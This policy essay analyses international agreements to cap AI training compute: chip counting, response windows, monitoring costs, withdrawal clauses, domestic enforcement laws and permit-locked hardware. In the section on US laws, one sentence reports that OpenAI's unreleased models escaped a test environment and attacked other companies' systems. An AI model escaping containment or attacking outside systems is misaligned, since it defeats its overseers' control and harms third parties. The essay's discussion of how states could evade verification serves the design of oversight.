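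Algorithms are the hardest to take back, because they are ideas. They would also keep improving while the agreement was working. Suppose a state keeps to its chip limits for five years while its researchers find ways to train a model with a tenth of the compute. When it leaves, the chips that inspectors have been counting can train ten times as many such models as when it joined. The Iran deal had a mild form of this problem because it permitted research on advanced centrifuges, but the negotiators could name the machines and limit the number under test. Nobody has a similar way to count better training methods.

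The staff would keep their skills, as the engineers at Yongbyon did through an eight-year freeze. AI researchers would lose even less, since most would carry on with permitted work. While the agreement lasted, inspectors could interview them, and it could protect those who reported a violation. After it ended, their own government would regard a researcher who talked to a foreign government as a spy.

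### When less compute is enough

Compute is worth monitoring only while dangerous models need a lot of it. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had driven most of the recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and outsiders had typically overestimated how many it used.

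Of the four existing proposals that cap training, two would ban only runs above 10²⁷ operations, so they would have permitted most of the year's Claude models. Both would also require a licence for runs above 10²⁵, which some of those models might have needed. The strictest proposal, which caps training at 10²⁴, would probably have banned any model near the frontier, but enforcing that cap would require monitoring clusters as small as 16 H100s.

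The problem worsens as algorithms improve. On the assumptions used above, a cluster of 10,000 H100s, about the smallest that satellites can find reliably, would take about nine and a half months to perform 10²⁶ operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, achieving the same result in the same time would take about 1,700 chips a year later and fewer than 300 the year after that, which would fit in three shipping containers.

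This is a rough calculation of the chips needed to repeat an old result, and the leaders would have moved on by then. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because finding better algorithms takes many experiments. A small hidden site would therefore struggle to keep up with the frontier, though it could still reproduce frontier results from two years earlier.

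Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar conclusion without choosing a rate. They split enforcement into three tasks: watching the known chips, keeping new ones from escaping, and finding hidden ones. As the compute needed for a violation falls, the first two become more expensive but remain possible, while the search for hidden chips fails. They assume that states successfully carry out the measures for all three tasks, and they leave out legal and commercial obstacles and how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

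They argue that if an agreement tracks every new chip, inspectors have to search for hidden sites only once, when a state joins. If a state left and later returned, inspectors would have to search again, and by then a smaller site would be enough to break the rules. The first agreement might begin with a search for clusters of 10,000 chips, and its replacement five years later with a search for clusters in buildings that satellites cannot distinguish from supermarkets. A second New START could restore most of what the first one showed about deployed warheads, but a second compute agreement probably could not do the same for hidden chips.

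### The case against counting chips

Sceptics object that inspectors cannot count AI as they would a weapon, and that one side would cheat. Two American think tanks, the R Street Institute and the National Institute for Public Policy, have published versions of this argument. A warhead has one purpose, but the chips that train a dangerous model also run hospital software and company accounts. Uranium also has civilian uses, but inspectors can measure how far a state has enriched it. No measurement of a chip can show whether a model that uses it handles customer service or attacks computer networks. A limit on chips would therefore affect the whole economy and still not cover model weights and algorithms, where much of the danger lies.

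The charge of cheating has considerable precedent, including North Korea's enrichment programme and Russia's 9M729 missile. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, argue that in technological competition Beijing uses all the tools of state power to secure as much asymmetry as possible for Chinese companies. An agreement with equal rules might produce such an asymmetry, because American newspapers, courts and disgruntled employees would expose an American violation sooner than anyone in China would expose a Chinese one, just as Russia could read American budgets after New START's data exchanges stopped. On this view the safest course is to stay ahead, and Bessent has called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

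The sceptics are right about weights and algorithms, but chips and data centres are physical objects that inspectors could count. According to an article in War on the Rocks, data centres and their power sources are visible, and an agreement could compel the operators to hand over logs. New START showed that monitoring doesn't depend on trust.

How much cheating matters depends on what the agreement is for. A hidden site of 10,000 chips would hold about one in 2,000 of the world's frontier AI chips. It would hardly matter to an agreement meant to stop either power from racing far ahead of the other, just as a few dozen extra warheads would not have upset the balance under New START. But it could defeat an agreement meant to ensure that nobody builds a model able to help design a biological weapon. So the sceptics' argument is much stronger against a ban on dangerous models than against an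 agreement to keep large training projects in view, and it will get stronger as the compute needed to train such models falls.

War on the Rocks cites the 1963 nuclear test ban talks as a precedent. Negotiators failed to agree on a complete ban because underground tests required intrusive checks, so they banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. A similar compute agreement would cover the largest clusters, where monitoring works best, and exclude smaller ones. The United States and the Soviet Union kept to the 1963 treaty but continued testing underground for nearly three more decades.

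## How long rivals would have to respond if a compute agreement broke down

If a country secretly began training a forbidden model, inspectors would need time to notice and its rival would need time to react. The response window is the time a state has to act after a rival starts to advance and before that advance is decisive. Like breakout time, it measures how much warning a government would get. Iran's breakout time stayed at about a year while Iran kept to the nuclear deal, and fell to days only after Iran dropped the limits. In AI, however, the response window could shrink even while both sides kept their promises, because a pause in training would not by itself stop either of them from installing more chips.

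*AI breakout time*, a September 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, proposes setting limits by breakout time, as the Iran deal did. An agreement would cap AI at a level from which a skilled, well-funded team would still need two to three years to build a gravely dangerous system. The margin is wide because AI progress is hard to predict. The last stretch may also be the quickest because strong models, unlike enriched uranium, help researchers produce the next ones. If the estimate were badly wrong, governments might still have a year to respond. Achieving this margin could mean destroying the weights of the strongest existing models.

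### A fixed gap and a growing stock of chips

The economist Li Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a different danger, in which one country uses a pause to overtake the other. The model has a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research, which speeds up as it gets more compute, and through diffusion, or picking up what the leader has already discovered. According to *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, much of China's progress comes from training on the output of American models and using algorithms discovered in the United States.

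Diffusion slows as the follower catches up, because the follower has less left to learn. Suppose the leader stops when it is 100 units ahead, and each month the follower gains 3.4 units through its own research and 13.2% of the remaining gap through diffusion. The follower starts by gaining 16.6 units a month, and at that rate it would close the gap in six months. But it gains only 69 units in the first six months and needs another six for the remaining 31. This example simplifies the model by holding the speed of the follower's own research constant. In the full model, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress, and the follower also takes 12 months to catch up.

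If both countries pause work on making their models more capable but continue safety research, the gap between them stays the same. They also keep installing chips, and Gan assumes that their compute doubles every six months. Quadrupling compute only doubles the pace of research, so a secret programme that began a year into the pause would do its own research twice as fast as one that began on the first day. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 after one year and 5.74 after two. It falls by less than half each year because diffusion does not speed up with compute.

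Anyone comparing the two countries' AI models during the pause would see no change, so the size of the lead is a poor guide to how much time the leader has. Also freezing the number of chips would remove this cause of the shrinking window. But the model assumes that research into better training methods stops during the pause. If it continued, the window would shrink faster.

### Detecting and restarting in time

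The leader keeps its lead if inspectors detect the follower's secret programme, and the leader restarts its own programme, before the follower can catch up. Once it has restarted, the leader must advance at least as fast as the follower can through its own research. If the pause is due to end before the follower could catch up, the scheduled restart protects the leader even if inspectors find nothing.

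The table below uses Gan's catch-up times, but the delays and the arithmetic are illustrative and don't come from the paper. It assumes that inspectors take five months to detect the programme and the leader takes another two to restart, for a total of seven months.

| Month of the pause in which cheating begins | Follower catches up after | Leader restarts after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 7 months | In time, with 5 months to spare |
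| 12 | 8.61 months | 7 months | In time, with 1.6 months to spare |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 7 months | In time, with about 3 days to spare |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 7 months | 1.3 months too late |

Inspectors would have to find the programme within 3.7 months for the leader to succeed at month 24. An inspection schedule fixed in advance, like New START's 18 visits a year, could be fast enough when the agreement began but too slow two years later.

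Two months may also be optimistic for a government's response. The United States took about nine years to respond with any countermeasures to the Russian missile tests behind the INF dispute. It spent part of that time working out what the tests meant, and one new missile was not going to change the military balance within months. But the episode shows that a government can have evidence of cheating for years before it acts.

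### The price of enough monitoring

Gan also asks whether two governments would accept such an agreement in the first place. More monitoring makes cheating riskier, but both countries have to pay for it. They will comply only if there is enough monitoring to make cheating unattractive, and they will join only if it costs less than they gain from cooperating. Both conditions fit in one line:

*k* / *w* ≤ *m* ≤ *G* / *c*

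Here *m* is the average number of findings a month that inspectors would make if a country were cheating, *w* is the response window in months, and *k* measures the temptation to cheat. *G* is what a country gains by cooperating instead of racing, and *c* is the cost of each unit of monitoring. As the window shrinks, the left side grows, so the agreement needs more monitoring, but the right side, the most that either country would pay, stays the same.

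In the paper's example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 from cooperating, 1.0 from racing and 3.2 from cheating successfully. Compared with racing, cooperating therefore gains 1.5 and successful cheating gains 2.2. The paper measures the temptation to cheat as the natural logarithm of the ratio 2.2/1.5, or 0.383. A unit of monitoring costs 27, so monitoring is worthwhile to each country only up to 0.056 findings a month. Deterring cheating takes 0.032 findings a month at the start of the pause, but 0.056 by month 18.9, when rivals would have only 6.89 months to respond. After that, deterring cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth.

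If monitoring cost half as much, the two countries could support cooperation until month 31.8. By then, too little of the planned three-year pause would remain for a cheating country to catch up before the scheduled restart. If monitoring cost twice as much, they would never begin. With a two-month restart time, cooperation would end at month 10.9 instead of month 18.9. In the illustration above, the governments would therefore have found the agreement too expensive before month 12, although the leader could still have responded in time.

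In the model's example, a low chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. At the start of the pause, inspectors would have a 32% chance of detecting a cheat before it caught up with its rival. A cheat that inspectors catch gets a payoff of only 1.0, which brings the average payoff from cheating down to 2.5, the same as for complying. Even if both governments paid the maximum, the chance of detection would be about 49%. An American president would struggle to win two thirds of the Senate for an agreement under which cheating would probably succeed.

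Governments have argued over much smaller doubts. In the 1963 test ban talks, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year while Washington asked for seven (Daley, 2026, *Proving the Negative*). Each number reflected a political judgement about how much uncertainty was tolerable.

### Secret cheating and open exit

The model describes a secret breach, in which a country advances while claiming to comply. If a country instead announces its exit or expels the inspectors, the detection delay is zero. With a two-month restart, the leader would then keep its lead even at month 24, with 3.7 months to spare.

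However, the country that leaves chooses when to do so, and it may have prepared. If it began a secret programme at month 24, ran it undetected for four months and then announced its exit, it would need only another 1.7 months to catch up, less than the two months its rival needs to restart. Some preparation, such as installing chips or planning the first training run, would not break the rules. A notice period would help only if monitoring continued until it ended. Finke's proposed agreement has a withdrawal clause like the INF Treaty's, whose notice period did not keep either side to the limits in 2019.

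Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why a state might prefer to leave an agreement openly rather than cheat in secret. Secret cheating may escape punishment for a while, but inspectors remain in the country, and a rival can use what they learn if the dispute turns into a war or an arms race. A state that first shuts the inspectors out faces an immediate response but denies its rival that information. The more the inspectors can see, the stronger the reason to leave openly.

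The catch-up times probably fit an open exit, after which a country could use all its declared chips, better than secret cheating. Gan assumes that a secret programme runs at the follower's normal speed, which would be difficult if inspectors were counting the country's chips. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), a summary of an interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, about 99% of the compute that matters for AI is in large data centres that states could declare, and a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace. A secret programme would therefore take longer than 12 months to catch up, unless the country also found a way to misuse its declared chips.

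Its rival could do the same, and the race that followed would be faster than the one the agreement had interrupted. The AI Futures Project calls the compute that builds up during a pause "dry tinder". Gan's figures give an idea of the effect. At the start of the pause, a country developing AI at full speed would need 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. After a two-year pause, with 16 times the compute, it would need about 6.5 months. Even if the leader stayed ahead, both governments would have much less time to make the new systems safe, though they would have two more years of safety research to draw on.

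### How far the dates depend on the assumptions

The 12-month catch-up time at the start of the pause is an input to the model, and the later figures are its results. The input comes from the AI Futures Project, which put the American lead at about four to eight months and estimated that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The group wrote up its proposals in roughly a week and called them tentative. In April 2026 Kyle Chan told a House committee that China's best models were behind by "several months or more", which is consistent with the estimated lead but does not narrow it.

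A more equal rival would leave much less time to respond. A follower with as much compute as the leader, still six months behind and learning nothing from the leader, would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and at the example's prices the agreement could not begin. If better security at the leading companies halved the speed at which the follower picked up the leader's discoveries, catching up would take 14.9 months instead of 12.

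The payoffs are invented, and Gan says that no evidence guides the value placed on survival or on strategic control. They also assume that a race between the two countries carries a 40% chance of catastrophe, against 80% in the scenario behind the rest of the model. With the scenario's figures, the leader would at first rather let a cheat get ahead than restart the race, so its threat to respond would not be believable and no amount of monitoring could deter cheating. The threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement then becomes too burdensome at month 10.4. Month 18.9 is therefore not a forecast of how long a real agreement would last. The direction of change is more reliable, because the window shrinks over time in every variant that had one to begin with.

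Being overtaken may not be decisive either. If the follower cheated from the first day and the leader waited out the full three years, the leader would still reach the most advanced AI first, at month 39.6, because the follower's own research runs at only about 13% of the leader's pace and, once ahead, it has nobody to learn from. In this model, the response window matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because it could give a country a military advantage.

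The model also includes only one follower. In practice, other countries and companies could advance during the pause, inside or outside the agreement. Inspectors would have to watch all of them, and the leader's time to respond would depend on which one could catch up fastest.

### What inspectors could give away

Gan counts the resources spent on monitoring but not the harm it might do to a country's security. Coe and Vaynman treat spending on inspections as negligible next to the cost of an arms race. They think the main obstacle is that inspectors who can see enough to confirm compliance can also see things that would help an enemy.

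Iraq in the 1990s is a clear case of inspections threatening the security of the state being inspected. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors wanted to enter them, but Saddam also lived there, and the United States was trying to organise a coup. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed inspections of such places even after it had suspended its weapons programmes, and American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. Between the world wars, Britain also resisted inspections, partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material were.

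In the early 1980s American negotiators of the INF Treaty demanded inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised they could not accept Soviet inspections on the same terms. The two sides settled on narrower access, including a sensor at one Soviet missile plant that could detect a banned missile without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

In Coe and Vaynman's own model, if monitoring revealed nothing except whether a state was arming, the two sides could always reach a deal, however quickly one could arm and however slowly the other could respond. With perfect monitoring, a state would see its rival's cheating at once and be no worse off than without an agreement. This fits an AI pause imperfectly, since a leader that has stopped loses ground while it restarts. But it suggests that how long Gan's agreement lasts depends heavily on what limits monitoring. If the only limit is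 money, governments can probably afford much more monitoring, and the agreement would last longer. If governments limit monitoring because it exposes their other secrets, the shrinking time to respond would require more intrusive inspections as the pause went on, and one government might refuse them long before the money ran out.

Daley applies the argument to data centres. Inspectors checking that a training run stayed below a limit might ask about chip inventories, network traffic and the work itself. They could then learn how quickly a country can mobilise its compute, where its bottlenecks are and which sites work on national security. Better software for analysing this data would help them detect cheating, but it would also let them extract more secrets from the same records, so the inspected state might hand over less. Yet a compute agreement needs prompt and detailed information, because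 rivals get no warning if inspectors find a forbidden model only after its owner has trained and copied it.

Technical safeguards might ease the conflict. *Verification for International AI Governance* estimates that its scheme for checking records without revealing them could work within a few years if governments made a serious effort. Daley is more cautious, calling it conjecture whether, when the other party is a hostile state, monitors could separate proof of compliance from everything else they might learn.

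## Exit clauses, expiry dates and domestic law for a compute agreement

A government determined to leave an agreement will leave, whatever the text allows. The exit terms still affect how much warning other states get and how easily a later government can return. Designers of a compute agreement could also write some of the monitoring into domestic law, or assign it to an international inspectorate or other member countries, so that no single leader could end it.

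### Why states want a way out

Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* compares an exit clause to insurance. A government that cannot foresee how a deal will turn out is more willing to join, and to accept stricter limits, if it knows it can leave. But a clause that makes leaving too easy encourages governments to quit whenever the rules become inconvenient, and partners who expect this put less effort into complying. If leaving is too hard, governments may stay out, or join and then break the rules.

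In *Exit, No Exit*, Koremenos and Nau (2010) studied how treaties handle withdrawal. Helfer reports that 60% of their random sample of 142 treaties had an exit clause, though more than half of the security agreements did not. The most common notice periods were six and twelve months. Among 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau examined, notice periods tended to be longer where members had more reason to cheat. Members of a compute agreement would have such a reason, because a country could gain a great deal by secretly training a forbidden model.

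*How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020), a study of 619 environmental agreements, found that states were more likely to sign those with longer notice periods, although few such agreements exist. This fits the insurance argument if each government wants to be able to leave, but also wants a delay before others can. It is unknown whether the finding holds for security agreements. The study also found that states prefer the kinds of exit clause they have signed before, which is a reason for AI treaties to borrow the "extraordinary events" clause from arms control.

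### Four months' notice or twelve

Finke borrows that clause for an agreement that caps the compute used to train any one model. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. If the members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A member could also withdraw at any time by citing extraordinary events and giving four months' notice.

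The four-month notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre to house them. Members must be free to train larger models before that country catches up, so the notice period cannot be longer than the construction time. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre is 12 months, but one developer has already finished a frontier facility in about four, and Finke uses the shorter time. A four-month notice period is at the 28th percentile of Koremenos and Nau's 86 agreements, towards the short end.

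Finke's figure is therefore a maximum, chosen to suit a member that needs to leave. The remaining members want as much notice as possible, but four months might be enough for them too if inspections continued to the last day. In Gan's example, a government needs two months to restart its AI programme, so it could be ready when the limits ended.

The calculation also depends on where the agreement sets the cap. Finke assumes a cap high enough that a training run needs a large data centre. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which about 1,000 H100s could perform in a month. A company might install that many chips in an existing building within weeks. By Finke's reasoning, the notice period would also have to be a matter of weeks.

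Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute instead ask for 12 months' notice. During that period, the withdrawing state would have to hand over or permanently disable its chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, so that it leaves without the hardware to train AI models. If it later tried to build superintelligence, other states could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force.

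| | Duration | Notice of withdrawal | What a leaving state must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | Unlimited | 6 months | Explain the extraordinary events |
| New START | 10 years, plus up to 5 | 3 months | Explain the extraordinary events |
| Paris Agreement on climate change | Unlimited | 12 months, after a three-year wait | Nothing further |
| Finke's proposal | 5 years, then agreed conditions, a 2-year extension or an end | 4 months | Cite extraordinary events |
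| Scher and colleagues' draft | Unlimited | 12 months | Cite extraordinary events, and surrender or disable its chip clusters |

Scher and colleagues say their terms go beyond those they could readily find in past treaties. Their nearest precedent for penalties after withdrawal is North Korea. The UN Security Council sanctioned it in 2006 even though it had announced its exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but North Korea kept building bombs. A government that leaves a compute agreement to train larger models will not give up the chips it needs. Its refusal would at least show other members its intentions early in the notice period. But an American president would have to ask the Senate to accept that leaving the agreement could cost the country nearly all its AI data centres, and Helfer's argument suggests many states would refuse to join on such terms.

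The draft would also let the agreement's governing council limit how many AI chips the world produced each year, to prevent members from stockpiling them for use after withdrawal. This could do more good because it would apply before any member left, and it would slow the build-up of chips that shortens the response window in Gan's model.

Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could build frontier AI, partly because of the relative success of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships. But that treaty let any party end it with two years' notice, provided it stayed in force for at least about 14 years. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended in 1936, the earliest date allowed. The treaty is better evidence for a long minimum term than for having no withdrawal clause.

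### A wait as long as a presidency

The Paris Agreement combines a waiting period with a notice period. No member could withdraw in the first three years, and withdrawal then took another 12 months (Huikuri, 2023). President Trump announced the American exit on 1 June 2017, but it took effect only on 4 November 2020, the day after the election he lost. The United States soon rejoined. When Trump returned to office in 2025, the three-year waiting period had passed, so the United States could leave with a year's notice.

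The two periods add up to four years, the length of a presidential term. If a compute agreement with the same terms took effect in January 2027, the United States could not lawfully leave until January 2031, two years into the next president's term.

The delay kept the United States in the agreement, but Trump said in the 2017 announcement that the country would stop implementing it immediately. A president could likewise refuse to admit inspectors under a compute agreement while remaining a member, as Putin did under New START. A later president could then resume inspections without a new Senate vote, but the inspectors would still have a gap in their records.

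A long notice period could also bind a member whose rival was cheating. Neither AI draft offers the obvious compromise of requiring long notice in ordinary circumstances but only a few weeks' notice once inspectors have confirmed a violation.

Huikuri notes that the Energy Charter Treaty protects existing investments for 20 years after a state leaves. A compute agreement could similarly require a former member to keep reporting on the chips it acquired as a member. But investors have money at stake and can take a state to arbitration, while nobody would have a comparable reason to sue over missing chip reports.

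### Expiry and renewal

A fixed term lets a hostile government end its participation without withdrawing, by declining to renew, but it also makes governments reconsider the agreement at a known time. The Non-Proliferation Treaty began with a term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. New START expired without a successor.

American presidential terms last four years, so a five-year agreement would always come up for renewal in a later term. New START came up for renewal 16 days into Joe Biden's presidency, whereas a renewal date in the middle of a term would give a new government time to learn what the monitoring provides.

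None of the eight earlier arrangements that Finke surveyed set conditions for ending once its purpose had been achieved. Finke therefore leaves the details of such conditions to the new organisation, an idea taken from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer. That convention committed its members mainly to research, and two years later they agreed on binding limits in the Montreal Protocol. Finke reverses the order, so that limits apply from the start and members agree later on how to relax them. These rules make refusal easy, because a member that wanted the cap to end could reject every proposed condition and then refuse the two-year extension. If the cap instead continued until every member agreed to lift it, a lagging country could hold the leader to it indefinitely.

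A known end date also gives companies time to prepare. Finke warns that developers would do so if they expected the agreement to lapse, and that members might have to tighten the limits in response. The Iran deal allowed similar preparation by letting Iran build advanced centrifuges without rotors two years before it could complete them. AI companies could buy chips, build data centres and design training runs without breaking a cap on training.

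In Gan's model, a country that starts cheating late in a pause cannot catch up before its rivals are due to restart, so it has little reason to try. A fixed term therefore discourages secret cheating near the end but encourages open preparation for the restart. Raising the cap in steps, as Finke envisages, would reduce the rush at the end.

### Laws that outlast the treaty

In some countries, a new leader cannot withdraw from a treaty without involving parliament. In October 2016 the South African government gave notice that it was leaving the International Criminal Court. A court ruled that the government needed parliament's approval first, and the government withdrew the notice in March 2017 (Helfer 2019, *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*). The constitutions of Kosovo and Moldova also give parliament a role in leaving treaties. The United States would need a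 similar rule if it adopted the "mirror principle" of *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements*, but American courts have never enforced one. Congress passed such a rule for NATO in 2023 and could write one into the law that puts a compute agreement into effect, but a president might ignore it.

A different kind of statute would keep the domestic part of the monitoring going after exit, rather than try to prevent exit. Such a law could arguably outlast the agreement. When Nauru ended a 1976 agreement that let its citizens appeal to Australia's highest court, one legal scholar argued that the statute implementing it was still in force.

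*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an AI treaty proposal published online as a companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would require each member to create or empower an agency that penalises forbidden research, and to pass any necessary laws. Governments could also place their own inspectors in large data centres. Scher and colleagues point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. Those inspectors do not depend on a treaty, so similar inspectors in data centres could keep counting chips after a country left the agreement.

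Existing American laws would do little to track compute. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, found in August 2026 that neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose that its unreleased models had escaped a test environment and attacked other companies' systems. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, would require developers to report such incidents to the government within 72 hours and to submit confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. As IFP describes them, these laws and bills deal with how companies manage risk, and they would not reveal how many chips a company has or where they are.

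The EU's AI Act comes closer because it contains a compute threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. An American president cannot repeal the act, but it covers models that companies offer in the EU, not those they keep for their own research, and it excludes military uses.

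Some governments would also learn more than others from their rivals' domestic disclosure laws. If a compute agreement collapsed, Beijing could read whatever American companies still had to publish, while Washington would probably learn little from Chinese regulators. A similar imbalance followed the end of New START's data exchanges. A statute could reduce the imbalance by requiring companies to report confidentially to their own government, but the reports would then no longer reassure the other side. They would mainly serve as a record that a later government could offer when it wanted to rejoin.

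A hostile president could still leave such laws unenforced or appoint officials who oppose them. Funding is also vulnerable. IFP wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year. Congress would presumably have to approve that money repeatedly, as it did the money for North Korea's fuel oil. Fees from data-centre operators would be a safer source of funding, though Congress could abolish those too.

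### Inspections that nobody has to request

Under most treaties, one government has to accuse another before inspectors can make a special visit. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, an article from the Uppsala research event of April 2026, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari argue that governments avoid accusing a suspect that has a powerful protector. They propose a network that would continuously collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing. An unexplained anomaly would trigger an inspection automatically.

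Inspections triggered by a published rule could have helped with Iran, which disconnected cameras in 2022 and cancelled an inspection agreement in 2025 after critical votes by the IAEA's board. Such inspections would give a government less of a grievance. But a hostile government could still cut off the data, as Iran did, or refuse entry after an alarm. Rules that produced many false alarms would also give it a respectable reason to do so.

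The voting rules for inspections matter even if no state leaves the agreement. Scher and colleagues' draft requires consensus on a council that would at first consist of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. The online draft requires only a majority of a 15-member council. Both drafts limit such visits to 20 a year in any one country and give that country a say in choosing the inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for these inspections, makes them harder to block, because a requested inspection proceeds unless three quarters of its council vote against it. A new government in Washington or Beijing could do more damage by staying in Scher and colleagues' agreement and blocking inspections than by leaving, because the agreement's limits would still appear to be in force.

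Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties. Two-country treaties relied on the parties to inspect each other in 95% of cases, while treaties with more members used an international organisation's inspectors about half the time. A neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. However, it would have trouble recruiting senior AI engineers, who can earn $500,000 or more a year, because international weapons inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000.

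An agreement with more members could also survive the departure of one. Open Skies continued after the United States left, although Russia followed a year later. If the United States left a compute agreement, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could keep recording who bought chips and chipmaking machines. But these countries rely on the United States for their security, and the American government might press them to stop.

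### Penalties that return by themselves

The Iran deal contained an automatic penalty, known as "snapback". Any party could report a serious breach to the UN Security Council. The UN's earlier sanctions on Iran would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Russia and China therefore could not use their vetoes to stop this. Britain, France and Germany started the process on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later.

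The procedure worked as designed, but it did not restore compliance. The threat of sanctions may have helped bring about the agreement on inspection procedures that Iran reached with the IAEA in Cairo during the 30 days. Once the sanctions had returned, Iran had less to gain from keeping that agreement, and it cancelled it in November. Russia and China weakened the sanctions by rejecting them as unlawful. The sanctions also returned more than six years after Iran's first breach and about three months after American and Israeli bombs had hit its enrichment plants.

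Snapback could penalise only Iran, so it was no remedy for the American withdrawal that had set off the crisis. In 2020 the United States tried to use snapback despite having left the deal, and most of the UN Security Council rejected the attempt. Drafters of a compute agreement would need to specify whether a state that leaves keeps the right to punish those that stay.

They would also need a penalty that works against both great powers. If Washington relaxed its controls on chip exports in return for Chinese compliance, the controls could return automatically after a breach. China would keep the chips it had already received, so the penalty would take effect only as those became outdated. The equivalent penalty against the United States would be for Taiwan and South Korea to stop supplying it with chips and memory, which they would be very reluctant to do. China would therefore have good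 reason to see such an agreement as one-sided.

### Small steps or one large agreement

Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* criticises Plan A, a proposed worldwide agreement that, by its own estimate, has a roughly 48% chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years. Friedman argues that monitoring can show whether a state has broken a rule, but cannot give it a reason to keep accepting the rule as its leaders and its relative power change. Friedman would instead begin with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side can reverse, along with withdrawal periods and domestic laws that can survive a change of leadership. Examples of these first steps include advance notifications, access to declared civilian data centres and shared tests for specific dangerous capabilities.

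The case against waiting is that AI may advance faster than diplomacy. The online draft advises against smaller first steps on the grounds that the danger is already clear and may not become much clearer before it is too late. Scher and colleagues, from the same institute, nonetheless sketch a hypothetical gradual route. The United States and China would first issue a joint declaration and begin tracking chips, then exchange confidential annual lists of their most consequential AI systems and data centres and notify each other of large training runs.

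Past agreements support parts of both arguments. The ozone treaties show that a modest first agreement can lead to binding limits within two years, though the ozone problem involved far less military rivalry. The Agreed Framework shows the risk of leaving the hardest steps until last, because it collapsed before North Korea had to dismantle anything. But less is lost when a small agreement ends. If a hostile government ended an exchange of lists, the other side would keep the lists it already had, whereas ending a cap on training would free up a stock of chips that had grown throughout the pause.

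Among the small steps, a register of new chips is more urgent than hotlines or shared safety guidelines, which could wait a year or two with little loss. Every unrecorded shipment adds to the number of chips that inspectors would later have to find, and the clusters capable of dangerous training are getting smaller. Registration would not require either country to stop training anything, so it might also be easier for the next government to accept.

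## Hardware controls, data-centre locations and preserved records

Exit clauses and domestic laws work only while a government observes them. Some proposals for a compute agreement rely instead on physical arrangements that a new government would inherit and could not quickly undo. For example, chips might need another country's permission to keep working, or data centres might be located where a rival could destroy them. A more modest design would let a state that left the agreement train any AI models it liked, but would keep a record of its chips in another country in case a later government wanted to rejoin.

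### Chips that need permission to run

An ordinary AI chip runs whatever its owner gives it. Engineers could pair it with a secure processor, a second chip that enforces agreed rules. Scher and Thiergart, drawing on work by Petrie, Aarne and others, describe one such design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG). The secure processor could save snapshots of the AI chip's memory or control which other chips it exchanges data with. An enclosure that detected tampering could destroy the chip.

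Similar hardware could make a chip depend on a permit that expires. The United States, China and an international agency could each hold a secret digital key. Before a permit ran out, they would use their keys to sign a new one naming the chip and the next expiry date. The chip's secure processor would check the signatures and, if enough were genuine, let the chip run until that date. The Agreed Framework and the Iran deal were fragile because an American president could end them by withholding money or a signature, but under this scheme withholding signatures would stop the chips.

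If both governments had to sign, either could shut down every chip in the other's country by refusing. If any two of the three signatures were enough, a government that left the agreement could not license its own chips without its rival or the agency, and it could not stop its rival's chips as long as the agency kept signing. The agency would then settle most disputes, so both governments would care a great deal about who ran it.

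The length of a permit determines how much computing a state could do after leaving the treaty. A training run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 7 million chip-hours on H100s. With 30-day permits, a state that left just after a renewal could finish that run on 10,000 chips. With seven-day permits, it could complete about a quarter of the run. But 100,000 chips could do the whole run in 70 hours, so the largest sites would need permits that lasted only a day or two. With permits that short, a network fault or a strike at the agency could halt the software of banks and hospitals.

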